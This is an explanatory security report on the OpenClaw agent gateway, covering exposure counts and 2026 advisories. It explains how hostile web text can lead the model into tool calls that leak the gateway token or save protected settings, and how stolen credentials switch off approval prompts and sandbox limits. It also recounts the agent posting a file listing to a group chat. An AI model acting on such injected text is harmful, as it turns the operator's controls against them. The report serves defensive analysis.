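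An OSV advisory lists the reach of the session tools as a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.14, with little practical risk for people who use the agent alone. The fix added a setting that limits which sessions the tools can read. That setting now defaults to its least restrictive value, and the maintainers close reports that call this default a vulnerability. Dana could restrict it further, but if Femi can run shell commands on the gateway's machine, he may still be able to read the stored conversations from the disk.

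### One trust boundary per gateway

The maintainers do not dispute any of this. Their rule limits each gateway to one operator or a team whose members trust each other. In their view, Dana gave Femi the agent's powers by pairing him with an agent that has a shell, so he is not breaking in when he reads Dana's conversation.

The rule has a good engineering rationale. To protect Dana from Femi inside one gateway, OpenClaw would have to check every file it reads, web page it opens and command it runs against the permissions of the person who asked. Those checks would be hard to make reliable because a shell can reach the same file in so many ways. Operating systems already keep one account's files from another, and separate machines isolate them better. If the maintainers advertised a weaker barrier inside the gateway, operators might trust it and let in people they should keep out.

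The rule is also why a session key only selects a history and gives its holder no authority, and why the maintainers close reports about missing per-user permissions on sessions. They have since added named roles that restrict what each teammate's connection can do, but they describe these as a help to people who work together, not as protection against hostile users.

The rule allows more than one person to use a gateway. The maintainers say a company team can share an agent if everyone is inside the same trust boundary and the agent does only business work. They recommend a dedicated machine with its own accounts and browser profile, and no personal accounts signed in. If Dana and Femi were equal partners with full access to web-1 and the books, a shared agent would give neither of them any new access.

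Operators trust most people only partly, but OpenClaw makes it easy to give them access to an agent. In January the maintainers published a half-joking "trust hierarchy" that gave the owner full trust and friends on the allowlist "limited trust". Pairing has no limited setting, though, so an operator who wants to give a friend less than the agent's full powers has to create a second agent with fewer tools. The document's examples included a family agent that could only read files inside a sandbox and a public agent with no access to files or a shell. An operator who just wanted a colleague to be able to ask about opening hours was unlikely to set up a separate agent.

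The document also records a small accident from the project's first day, when a friendly tester asked the agent to list every file under the home directory and it posted the whole listing to a group chat. The agent did what an accepted user had asked. The maintainers concluded that harmless-looking requests can leak information, since file names may reveal projects and how a system is set up.

Pairing doesn't show operators how much access they are granting. Dana sees a code and a question about whether an account may talk to her bot, but under the maintainers' rule, she is deciding whether Femi may use a shell on web-1. The rule accurately describes what the software can enforce, but it works only if operators understand it before they approve anyone.

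### From a home computer to the open internet

Many early users also ignored the assumption that the gateway would listen only on its own machine. According to Cruz, a researcher at the security-ratings company Bitsight, they tended to do this because they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. They rented a cheap cloud server, as online influencers were recommending, and configured the gateway to accept outside connections. The control page then would not work normally over an unencrypted connection. The error message listed two alternatives, using a private network or opening the page on the gateway's own machine, and also included the name of a setting that would relax the check.

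Some users switched on that setting, and the page then needed only a token or password. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from outside and forwards them to the gateway from the same machine. The forwarded connections could look local to the gateway. Cruz warns that this could leave the gateway open to anyone without a login.

Strangers soon found such machines. Cruz quotes operators who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the model with hostile text, but the more capable ones ignored the model and targeted the gateway's WebSocket connection.

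### What the exposure counts counted

Published counts of exposed gateways range from about 21,000 to about 245,000. The counts increased more than tenfold in a few months, but much of that increase comes from differences in how people counted. The figures come from Censys, Cruz, the SecurityScorecard STRIKE team's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and two scans that appear in ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*.

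| Figure | Source and date | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys, 31 January 2026 | Gateways whose control page had "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" as its title |
| More than 30,000 | Cruz, 27 January to 8 February | Distinct gateways that answered on port 18789 on at least one day |
| More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, February | Exposed gateways, in a running count that began with internet addresses showing a control page |
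| About 245,000 | Two scans added together, spring 2026 | About 65,000 from one and 180,000 from the other |

The Censys figure is the easiest to interpret because it describes one day and the search behind it is public. It may be slightly low, because Censys searched for the program's two older names a day after it had become OpenClaw. Censys also reported that most of the gateways still required a token, so a stranger could load the page but not use the agent without getting past the login.

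Cruz's total is higher partly because it covers 13 days, so it still counts installations that someone tried for an afternoon and then deleted. But the scan checked only OpenClaw's default port. Reverse proxies usually listen on an ordinary web port, so the scan probably missed many gateways behind them, including some with no login.

The figure of 135,000 is harder to pin down because the total kept changing. STRIKE's report of 9 February had a public dashboard that updated every 15 minutes, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gave higher figures in their titles. The rise is too steep to attribute to new installations alone. A wider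 search, or addresses that stayed on the list after the gateway had gone, could account for part of it.

STRIKE also tried to estimate how many gateways an attacker could take over. SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine both report that 12,812 were open to remote code execution, which means an outsider could run programs on the machine. They also say that 63% of gateways were vulnerable, but 12,812 is only 45% of 28,663. SecurityScorecard's own summary gives 35.4%, which would fit a total of about 36,000. The most likely explanation is that the percentages come from different times or use different definitions of "vulnerable", so none of them should be applied to the 135,000.

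SiliconANGLE blames part of the exposure on OpenClaw accepting connections from the whole internet "out of the box", but Censys and the maintainers say an ordinary installation listens only locally. SiliconANGLE's claim may be true of container images.

The largest of the four figures is the least reliable. ThaiCERT, a Thai computer-security agency, cites a report by the security firm Cyera and gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000 exposed servers. A range makes sense if two scans of the internet produced different counts. Adding the two numbers gives 245,000 but counts twice every server that both scans found. Even the range is a poor measure of how many servers were vulnerable to the four flaws Cyera had found, because servers with the April patch were no longer affected.

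Later counts differed even more. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, reported that Censys had confirmed 63,070 live gateways on 31 March, well below the February peak. According to Claw Times, an executive of the security firm Cato Networks also checked Censys at the RSAC 2026 conference and got nearly 500,000. The lower number is more credible as a count of working gateways because it includes only machines that responded to a probe as OpenClaw does. That still leaves more than 63,000 machines whose security depends on their logins and on their owners installing updates.

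All of these scans looked for control pages and open ports, so they could not find gateways exposed only through chat. If Dana changed her Telegram policy to `open` and put `*` on the allowlist, any Telegram user could ask her agent to run a command on web-1. The scans would still miss her gateway, because it listens only on its own machine.

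## January to April 2026: attacks on the gateway's own login and permissions

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University counted 470 advisories against OpenClaw, which arrived in three waves and averaged more than six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of the month, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch. The other 247 came in March and early April, as more researchers took an interest and the project got better at handling their reports.

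The third wave is the largest, but reports came in fastest in late February, at twelve or thirteen a day. These figures include only flaws that were found and published, so the counts partly reflect how hard people looked. A gateway with fewer advisories than OpenClaw may be safer, or it may have been examined less.

The study counts the advisories by component at two dates:

| Component | February set | Full set, to 15 April |
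|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket connection | 40 | 121 |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 |
| Tools, such as file access and the browser | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| The machine's operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 |
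| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway connection and the channel adapters account for just over half of the full set. Command policy was the largest group in February. Its count then rose by 31, but its share fell from 24% to 16% because the other groups grew faster.

The study's overall figures use all 470 advisories, but its detailed analyses of the components still use the February set, so the two columns aren't interchangeable. The detailed analysis of the gateway covers 40 advisories, 13 of them high-severity, while the full set has 121 gateway advisories, with 47 rated high and 7 critical. Combining "35 channel advisories" with "470 in total" would understate the channel adapters' share by more than two thirds. One detailed analysis also uses a different grouping, adding the 17 sandbox advisories to the 40 on tools. The February set doesn't cover the whole month, since the first two waves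 alone total 223 advisories.

The detailed analyses are more useful for explaining how the flaws worked. Several of the gateway's worst flaws let an attacker use the same controls Dana uses.

### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

When Dana logs in to OpenClaw's control page, her browser stores the gateway's token so that she doesn't have to enter it again. The page can connect to a gateway at another address, and in early versions a link to the page could include that address. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to whatever address the link contained and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore get Dana's token by persuading her to open a link containing the address of a server the attacker controlled.

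This flaw is CVE-2026-25253 (a CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw). It came from assuming that whoever wrote the link had the right to choose where the page would connect. According to OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), an attacker who stole the token gained operator-level access to the gateway and could then change the sandbox and tool settings and run programs on the gateway's machine. The flaw affected any installation where someone had logged in to the control page, and it scored 8.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

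Making the gateway listen only on its own machine didn't prevent the theft, because Dana's browser was already on that machine and made the outgoing connection. The restriction could still have kept the thief from using the token, since an outsider could not connect to the gateway. The security firm depthfirst, which had reported the flaw, describes a way around this in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). The gateway accepted WebSocket connections started by any website, so if Dana visited a hostile page even once, the page could use her browser to reach her gateway and log in with her token.

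The researcher then got past the approval prompts and the sandbox without finding a flaw in either. The stolen token carried permission to change both, so the researcher used the gateway's ordinary controls to turn off the prompts and run commands directly on the machine instead of in the container. depthfirst describes the approval prompts as a default, but they are not a default in OpenClaw's later documentation. A gateway with Dana's settings would already have had the prompts turned off.

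The fix makes the control page ask the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. It works if the user notices that the address is wrong. OSV gives the fixed version as 2026.1.29, and The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates its release to 30 January. The advisory lists versions up to 2026.1.28 as vulnerable, while depthfirst lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1. The two ranges appear to cover the same releases, because OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* (2026), a record of a different flaw, lists no version between 2026.1.24-1 and 2026.1.29.

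Updating the software does not cancel a leaked token. depthfirst advised anyone who suspected a leak to replace the token as well.

### ClawJacked: a web page that counted as local

Four weeks later Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of AI agents and other software, published another way for a website to take over a local gateway. In this attack, which its researchers called ClawJacked, the website guessed the gateway's password. It worked because the gateway relaxed its defences for connections from its own machine.

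Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading data on another, but they don't apply that rule to WebSocket connections, so the program that receives the connection has to check which website it came from. Elad Luz, the company's research lead, reviewed the protections browsers had at the time. Chrome and Edge had begun asking for permission before a page contacted the local network, but not for WebSockets. Firefox's version covered WebSockets but was on by default only for people who used the strict privacy setting. Safari blocked such connections from secure pages. Most users therefore relied on the gateway to do the check.

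By late February OpenClaw did check, but Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, found that the check covered only the control page and the web chat. It skipped command-line clients, phone apps and nodes, which do not run in a browser. But each client reported its own type, so a web page could claim to be one of the exempt clients.

The gateway separately tested whether a connection was local by checking the network address it came from. A page open in Dana's browser passed this test, just as her command-line client did, because both ran on her machine. Two protections then stopped applying.

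The first was the limit on password guesses. An outside client that failed ten times in a minute had to wait five minutes, but the gateway neither limited nor recorded failures from its own machine. In a lab test, Luz made more than 300 guesses a second from a web page, enough to try a list of 10,000 passwords in about half a minute. With the five-minute wait, the same list would take more than three days, and the victim would have to keep the page open the whole time.

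The gateway also did not require the operator to approve new devices that connected locally. Once the page had the right password, it could register as a trusted device without Dana seeing anything.

Both exemptions relied on OpenClaw's usual assumption that local connections are trustworthy. That is often reasonable for programs the owner has installed, but not for even a properly working browser, because it runs code from every site its user visits.

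The page would have gained a session with administrator permissions. According to Luz, such a session can read every conversation, send messages as the user's bot, change the gateway's configuration and alter the approval rules on nodes. It can also add scheduled jobs, which would keep running after Dana closed the page. An attacker could use the session to reach web-1 through the agent or directly through the gateway.

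Sources disagree about how serious this flaw was. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), any website could take over a developer's agent without "user interaction". The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the gateway used a password instead of a token, the password was guessable, and the victim opened the hostile page.

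The maintainers' description is more accurate, and Oasis's own scenario includes the password. Nobody could guess a long random token like the one from OpenClaw's setup program at 300 tries a second, but an operator who had chosen a weak password instead could be badly exposed. Oasis Security reports that the maintainers rated the flaw's severity as high, while the public record rates it as moderate overall, with scores of 7.5 and 5.7 under two versions of the same scale.

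The maintainers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. The gateway now checks the website behind every direct browser connection, limits password guesses from browsers, including browsers on its own machine, and no longer silently approves browser clients other than its control page. Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but the advisory gives 2026.2.25. Techzine probably took the number from the release date, which The Hacker News (2026) reports as 26 February. NVD (2026) later listed the flaw as CVE-2026-32025.

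The new check applied to direct connections. Some operators put a trusted proxy in front of the gateway to log users in and confirm their identity to the gateway, and connections forwarded by the proxy followed different rules. OSV (2026) records a high-severity flaw in this setup, also caused by a failure to check where a browser connection came from. Version 2026.3.11 fixed the flaw, but operators who used a trusted proxy and had updated only to 2026.2.25 remained vulnerable.

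### Scopes that a client could claim for itself

OpenClaw divides an operator's authority into named permissions called scopes, so a program can log in to the gateway without receiving all of them. A program can send messages to the agent with `operator.write`, approve waiting commands with `operator.approvals`, and change the configuration with `operator.admin`.

When a program connects, it requests scopes, and the gateway is supposed to compare them with what an operator has approved for that device. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry on CVE-2026-22172, describes a case where this comparison did not happen. Some background programs logged in with the shared token or password and presented no device identity, so the gateway had no approved list to check. It let them keep whatever scopes they requested, so a program could give itself administrator access.

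Version 2026.3.12 fixed the flaw. GitLab rates its severity 9.9, and the security company Averlon rates it 10 in *OpenClaw*. Those scores reflect how much a program could gain more than how many installations were at risk, since an attacker first needed the shared token or password. If only Dana has that credential, the flaw gives her nothing new, because she can already change everything. The flaw matters if she has also given the credential to a program with a smaller job, such as a script that gets yesterday's sales figures from the agent, because anyone who took over that script could rewrite the gateway's configuration.

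The same mistake appeared again in gateways behind a trusted proxy. According to OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18* (2026), the control page's connection there could obtain administrator authority before anyone had paired the device or the gateway had checked what the proxy allowed. GitLab notes in its entry on the flaw that control-page sessions using the shared token or password were not affected, because OpenClaw treats anyone who has either as a trusted operator. The March flaw crossed a security boundary only because the programs involved were not control pages.

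Chat commands could bypass the gateway's scope check even when it compared scopes correctly. An operator can approve a waiting command by typing `/approve` in a conversation. GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) explains that in February a program with only the `operator.write` scope could do this too. The gateway would have refused a direct approval request from that program. But when the program sent `/approve` as a chat message, the gateway forwarded the request through an internal client with full privileges, and the approval went through.

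In March, the `/allowlist` command turned out to have a similar fault. According to GitLab's entry for GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9, a program with `operator.write` could use the command to change the sender allowlist, although the gateway let only administrators make that change directly. If Dana had given a program permission only to send messages to her agent, that program could have added a stranger to the list of people the agent obeys.

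Both faults arose because two routes led to the same function and only one had a permission check. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this the main structural weakness in OpenClaw. Its developers wrote a separate check wherever the code needed one, so every new route depended on someone remembering to add it. The researchers recommend sending every request, whatever its route, through a single checkpoint that examines who started it, what they asked for and with which details. That would be a large change to existing software, and the February and March repairs dealt with individual routes.

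### From a tool call to new approval rules

Suwansathit and colleagues also describe how three flaws could combine into a takeover that starts with the model.

The first two flaws were in the code that sends OpenClaw's outgoing messages and the tool that lets the model use the gateway. Both accepted a gateway address from whoever called them, and OpenClaw then sent its token to that address when it tried to connect. Text on a web page could therefore mislead the model into making a tool call that sent the token to an attacker's server. CVE-2026-25253 had the same effect when a person opened a link.

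The third flaw let an attacker who had the token take control of a node. OpenClaw's function for running commands on nodes could also replace a node's approval rules, so the attacker could add their own program to the list of permitted commands. The node would then run the program without anyone's approval.

Each of these choices makes some sense by itself. Operators do sometimes move a gateway to another address. The approval rules on web-1 need protection even from someone who may run any command there, though it might seem otherwise, because the rules limit which commands run and anyone who can edit them can remove those limits.

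The fixes restricted the address to the gateway's own machine, on its usual port, or to a remote address the operator had configured. They also stopped the node function from changing the approval rules. OpenClaw's code change *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* directs callers to a separate set of functions for editing those rules.

The study's team reconstructed the chain by comparing the code before and after each repair, which is good evidence that the individual flaws existed but weaker evidence that the whole sequence would work on an ordinary installation. They call the result "unauthenticated", and the attacker does start without a login, but must get the model to make the right tool call and then reach the gateway to use the token. depthfirst had already pointed out that a stolen token is no use against a gateway that listens only on its own machine, unless there is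 some other way in. The chain would therefore have worked best against the tens of thousands of gateways that accepted outside connections.

The maintainers also describe the address flaw in milder terms than the study does. In text reproduced by the security company Miggo, they write that the flaw usually results in a connection attempt that ends in an error, though a caller could use it to find out which machines on a network respond. They add that typically only authenticated operators and trusted automation can make such tool calls, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026). That restriction offers less protection when a model follows hidden instructions, because the model makes its tool calls on a trusted operator's behalf.

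The study's references lead to different flaws from the ones it describes. For the address flaw, it cites the advisory for CVE-2026-25253, which is the browser-link flaw. GitLab's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) connects the same code change to CVE-2026-26322, which has a severity of 7.6 and was fixed in version 2026.2.14.

For the approval rules, the study cites GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58, but that advisory describes a different, related flaw. Averlon's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* explains that a program asking to run a command on a node could include a claim that someone had already approved the command. The gateway forwarded the claim, and the node accepted it. The OSV record lists four code changes that fixed this flaw, and the change the study analyses isn't among them.

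The neighbouring flaw was, if anything, easier to exploit, because an attacker needed only `operator.write` and did not have to edit any rules. Since version 2026.2.14, the gateway discards such approval notes and attaches its own only when it finds a matching approval in its records. It also ties each approval to the device that requested it, so another program can't reuse the approval.

In an advisory from July, GitLab describes another function that could send the gateway's credentials to an address the model supplied. This time the address had to be on the same machine, so an attacker would have needed a program already listening there.

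### The April flaw: a model that could change protected settings

A misled model could also misuse the owner's configuration tool, without needing a stolen token. The tool lets Dana ask for a different model or a change in how the bot behaves in groups without opening a file. GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr describes a denylist, a hand-written list of forbidden settings, that was not updated as the software changed.

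The list had already failed once that month. Version 2026.4.20 closed an earlier set of gaps, which GitLab describes under GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc. Until then, a misled model could change the sandbox rules, the gateway's login settings, the choice of plugins and the protections on files. The fix still left gaps, which OSV lists as settings that affected how commands ran, which proxy the gateway used, where it forwarded credentials and what operators were allowed to do. The model could save these changes, so they would survive a restart and outlast the conversation in which someone had misled it.

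A project that adds settings every week will eventually forget to add one to a denylist of this kind, because the omission has no visible effect. Suppose a developer adds a setting that sends the gateway's traffic through another server. The setting works and the tests pass, and the developer may not know that the denylist exists, since it is in a different part of the code. The model can now change the setting, and nobody finds out until a researcher or an attacker tries it.

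Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The tool now allows changes only to a short list of prompt and model settings and to the rules about when the bot needs a mention. If a developer forgets to update the list, the model can't change something it should be able to change. Somebody notices and complains, and the gateway is safe in the meantime. The allowlist is less convenient for Dana, who has to make more changes herself. It may also leave a small opening, since a misled model that can edit prompt settings might be able to save an instruction for itself to use later.

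The maintainers rated this flaw high, and the security company Corgea lists it at 8.8. The maintainers kept their rating even though only the owner's agent has the configuration tool and an attacker would first have to mislead the AI model. They treat the AI model as untrusted, and the denylist was the barrier between it and the operator's settings.

### Escalation by changing the rules

Suwansathit and colleagues observe that attackers who want more power over an agent often rewrite the rules on what it may run. In conventional software, they would more likely look for a memory error or a flaw in the core of the operating system. Most of the cases above follow the pattern for attacks on agents. depthfirst's researcher switched off the prompts through the gateway's own controls, and the denylist flaw let a model save settings that OpenClaw then applied as designed. The operating system handled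 the resulting commands normally because the program running them had permission to do so.

An operating system normally prevents a program running under a limited account from giving itself more permissions, because it stores the permissions where the program cannot write to them. OpenClaw, however, lets an operator edit its rules remotely, so anyone who obtains the operator's credentials can edit them too.

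Suwansathit and colleagues propose requiring a separate, more trusted procedure for changing approval rules remotely. OpenClaw has partly done this by moving those changes into separate functions. But Luz lists those functions among the ones an administrator session can use, so a thief who obtains full operator access can still rewrite the rules on web-1.

Approval prompts and OpenClaw's sandbox settings can still restrain a misled model that can't change them. Somebody who controls the gateway can change them, so Dana also needs limits that the gateway can't edit. She could run the node program on web-1 under an operating-system account that has no access to the backup folder. An attacker who changed every setting in OpenClaw would then still need a flaw in the operating system, or another password, to delete the backups.

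## January to April 2026: mistaking one sender for another

Someone who can pass for Femi or Dana in a chat doesn't need the gateway's token, because the agent already acts on Femi's and Dana's messages. The channel adapters are supposed to block impostors. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 35 channel advisories in their February set, which cover 15 platforms, into three groups. In 13, a stranger could get past the sender allowlist because the adapter compared the wrong detail. In ten, the adapter accepted messages without proof that the chat platform had sent them. In the other 12, adapters leaked credentials or passed hostile content from genuine senders to the model. For example, one adapter wrote Telegram bot tokens to a debug log, where anyone who could read the log could copy them.

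### Account numbers and account names

Most chat platforms give each account a permanent identifier, often a long number, and let its owner choose a name for other people to see. Femi's Telegram account might have the number 2002 and the username `@femi`. If he gives up the username, the account keeps the same number.

An allowlist should therefore contain the number. But names are easier to remember and to recognise in a settings file, and several of OpenClaw's adapters accepted them.

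Nextcloud Talk is a chat service that organisations can run on their own servers. Each message reaches OpenClaw with the sender's permanent ID and a display name, which any user can change. OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's plugin accepted a sender if either one matched an entry on the allowlist. If an operator listed the permanent ID `alice`, the plugin also accepted anyone who had changed their display name to "alice". The spoof worked in direct messages and in rooms, and it required no special rights on the Nextcloud server.

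The flaw affected only people who had installed the separate Nextcloud Talk plugin. Versions up to 2026.2.2 had the flaw. Version 2026.2.6 fixed it by no longer passing the display name to the function that checks senders, so the function can no longer compare it.

The Telegram adapter also accepted either a number or a name, but impersonating someone took more luck. Two Telegram accounts can't have the same username at once, so a stranger could not just copy Femi's. However, users can give up a username, and someone else can then claim it. If Dana had put `@femi` in her allowlist and Femi later chose a new username, whoever claimed the old one could have given her agent orders without any change to her settings. VulnCheck's *Identity Spoofing via Mutable Username in Telegram Allowlist Authorization* calls such names "recycled usernames".

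The Nextcloud flaw scores 9.3 and the Telegram flaw 6.9 on the same version of the severity scale. Both are rated as easy attacks that require no earlier access, and the scores differ only because of the expected harm. That is odd, since a stranger accepted on either channel can ask the agent for much the same things. A better reason to rate the Telegram flaw lower is that an attacker has to wait for a listed username to become free.

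OpenClaw's developers had deliberately designed it to match senders by name. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the project's automated tests checked that this matching worked. One Telegram test confirmed that a sender listed by username could give the agent tasks in a group. Because that test passed, the test suite did not reveal the flaw. When the maintainers fixed the adapter, they renamed the test and reversed it, so that it now passes only if the adapter blocks the message.

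OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) lists 2026.2.14 as the fixed version, which accepts only numeric IDs. That change alone would have locked out every legitimate sender listed by username. The maintainers therefore added a warning to the security audit and extended the repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each username's numeric ID through Telegram and save it in the allowlist.

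The maintainers describe this conversion as "best-effort". It needs the bot's token, and it can find only the account that has the username now. If a stranger had already taken `@femi`, the command would presumably save the stranger's number, and the stranger would keep access even after giving up the username. Operators who convert an old list should check that each number belongs to the person they meant.

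### Webhooks and signatures

A permanent number is useful only if it came from the platform. Dana's Telegram adapter collects messages from Telegram's servers, so the sender numbers come from Telegram. Other adapters use a webhook, where the platform sends messages as web requests to an address the operator has registered. If that address is open to the internet, anyone who finds it can also send requests there with any sender number.

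Many platforms prove the origin of a request with a keyed signature. In a common method called HMAC, the platform and the gateway share a secret key, *k*. For each message *m*, the platform calculates a short code, HMAC(*k*, *m*), and sends it with the message. The gateway repeats the calculation and checks that its result matches the code it received. Someone without the key can't produce the right code, and a code copied from one message won't match another.

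Suwansathit and colleagues recommend HMAC with the SHA-256 hash function for webhook signatures, but an adapter has to use the method its platform supports. Telnyx, a phone service, signs its webhooks with a private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key. Telegram uses a simpler method, sending a secret string with each request.

OpenClaw could check these proofs, but some adapters let requests through unchecked when the operator hadn't supplied what the check needed. OSV's *OpenClaw has Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allowing Unauthenticated Requests* (2026) describes a voice-call plugin that accepted unsigned requests if the operator hadn't configured Telnyx's public key. Engineers call this failing open. A check that failed closed would have rejected the requests, and the operator would soon have noticed that calls weren't working.

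The Telegram adapter had a similar fault in its optional webhook mode. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Telegram webhook request forgery (missing `channels.telegram.webhookSecret`) → auth bypass* (2026) reports that the adapter could accept requests without checking for Telegram's secret string if the operator had never set one. An outsider who could reach the webhook address could then forge a message containing Dana's account number. *CVE-2026-28454*, a page by AISLE, the security firm credited with analysing a closely related Telegram advisory, warns that such messages could pass the sender allowlist and run privileged bot commands. Replacing usernames with account numbers would not have stopped them. Dana's gateway was safe from this flaw because it uses the default mode, in which it collects messages from Telegram.

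Developers also added exceptions to make signature checks work on their own machines. Twilio, another phone service, computes its signature partly from the web address it calls. A developer testing on a laptop may use a tunnel such as ngrok, which gives the laptop a public address and forwards requests to it. The gateway then computes the signature from the local address, while Twilio used the public one, so the signatures don't match and the gateway rejects genuine requests.

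OpenClaw had an option to work around this for ngrok's free service. According to OSV's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026), turning it on let through requests without a valid signature. The exception relied on requests arriving from the gateway's own machine, but an outsider's request sent through a tunnel also arrives from there. ClawJacked also depended on OpenClaw trusting local connections. Since the fix, the option only helps the gateway work out the public address, and the gateway still checks the signature.

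Suwansathit and colleagues write that exceptions like this disabled the check in production. That may be true of some of the ten advisories, but the Twilio exception and the plugin containing it were both off by default, and people typically exposed the address this way during development. The documentation had called the option "less secure", which was too mild for a setting that turned off the proof of origin.

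Proxies caused a related problem. A proxy often adds headers (labelled notes attached to a web request) to record the address the visitor originally used. A visitor can write these headers too, unless the proxy overwrites them. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes how some installations trusted the headers when verifying webhooks, which let an outsider influence the check. The repaired plugin ignores the headers unless the operator has listed the proxy as trusted.

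A valid signature also doesn't show that a request is new. Someone who obtains a genuine Twilio request can resend it with its signature, so the gateway has to recognise repeats. GitLab's *OpenClaw's voice-call Twilio replay dedupe now bound to authenticated webhook identity* (2026) describes a gateway that recognised them by a header the signature didn't cover. A sender who changed that header could make the gateway process the same event twice. The maintainers fixed this by basing the comparison on details the gateway had authenticated.

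### Slash commands, reactions and buttons

Besides sending ordinary messages, people can also contact a bot by using a slash command, adding an emoji reaction or pressing a button. OpenClaw handled these in separate code, some of which skipped the sender check.

On Slack, an operator could let anyone in the workspace send the agent direct messages but reserve privileged slash commands for certain people. OSV's *OpenClaw Slack* (2026) records that when direct messages were set to `open`, the slash-command code let anyone who could message the bot run the privileged commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-28392* classes this as privilege escalation. Version 2026.2.14 applies the same access lists to slash commands as to other messages.

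Discord reactions gave strangers a weaker form of access. When someone reacts to one of the bot's messages, OpenClaw can add a note about it to the session. Up to version 2026.2.24, the gateway checked who sent a direct message but not who reacted to one. A Discord user who was not on the allowlist could therefore add a note to a session by reacting to the bot's message. According to Corgea's copy of the advisory, this did not run a command by itself, and the effect depended on what the operator had automated. It was probably harmless for most people, but it would matter to an operator who had told the agent to treat a thumbs-up as permission to continue.

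The maintainers' fix was meant to apply the same checks to reactions as to messages in direct chats, group chats and Discord servers, and it added similar checks for Slack. GitLab dates that advisory to 3 March. Ten days later, it published another about reactions in Discord servers. The gateway still wasn't checking those reactions against the operator's lists of permitted members and roles, and it queued the resulting notes as trusted system events.

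Researchers kept finding similar gaps:

| Route | Published | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack buttons and forms | 4 March | Some presses and submissions reached a session before the full sender check | GitLab |
| Discord slash commands | 3 April | Commands bypassed the list of permitted group chats | GitLab |
| QQBot slash commands | 2 July | Commands could run before the gateway consulted the sender allowlist | GitLab |
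| Telegram buttons | 2 July | A press could count as coming from an authorised sender before the gateway consulted the command allowlist | GitLab |

The Slack flaw let an unauthorised workspace member add text to someone's session, but did not by itself give the member control of the machine. The QQBot flaw seems more serious because it let the command itself through, although the harm would depend on which commands were available.

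### Would one shared check have prevented this?

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for identifying senders, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 allowlist advisories. There is a good case for this, because developers made the same mistake on one platform after another, even though each platform's documentation explains which identifier is permanent. The Nextcloud and Telegram fixes mostly removed code, so the safer design had been available from the start. The argument gained further support in July, when GitLab published an advisory about Slack allowlists that could still match changeable display names, months after the maintainers had corrected the same mistake elsewhere.

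Still, the evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as "all 13". A shared function has to be given the permanent field for each platform, and an adapter's developer could still give it the wrong one. The developers had also wanted names to work, so a shared function written with that aim might have spread the flaw to every channel at once. OpenClaw seems to have had some shared code already, since the study describes a common file, `allow-from.ts`, that adapters check senders against.

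The study's wider recommendation is more convincing than the claim about a single function. Every new adapter would have to use a common interface that makes the developer state whether an identifier can change and how the adapter verifies webhooks. Reviewers could then check those statements against the platform's documentation. The maintainers had taken a small step in this direction by February, when the Telnyx fix added stronger tests and what GCVE's *GHSA-4hg8-92x6-h2f3* (2026) calls a "centralized verification helper."

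Even a perfect shared function protects only the code that calls it, and the code for Discord reactions did not check the sender lists at all. To prevent such missing checks, every request would have to pass through a single checkpoint, which Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend.

### ServiceNow and the email address

Commercial products have also misidentified senders. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal work. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The outside service first uses a secret to prove that it may connect. ServiceNow then links the sender to a ServiceNow account, and the bot acts with that account's permissions.

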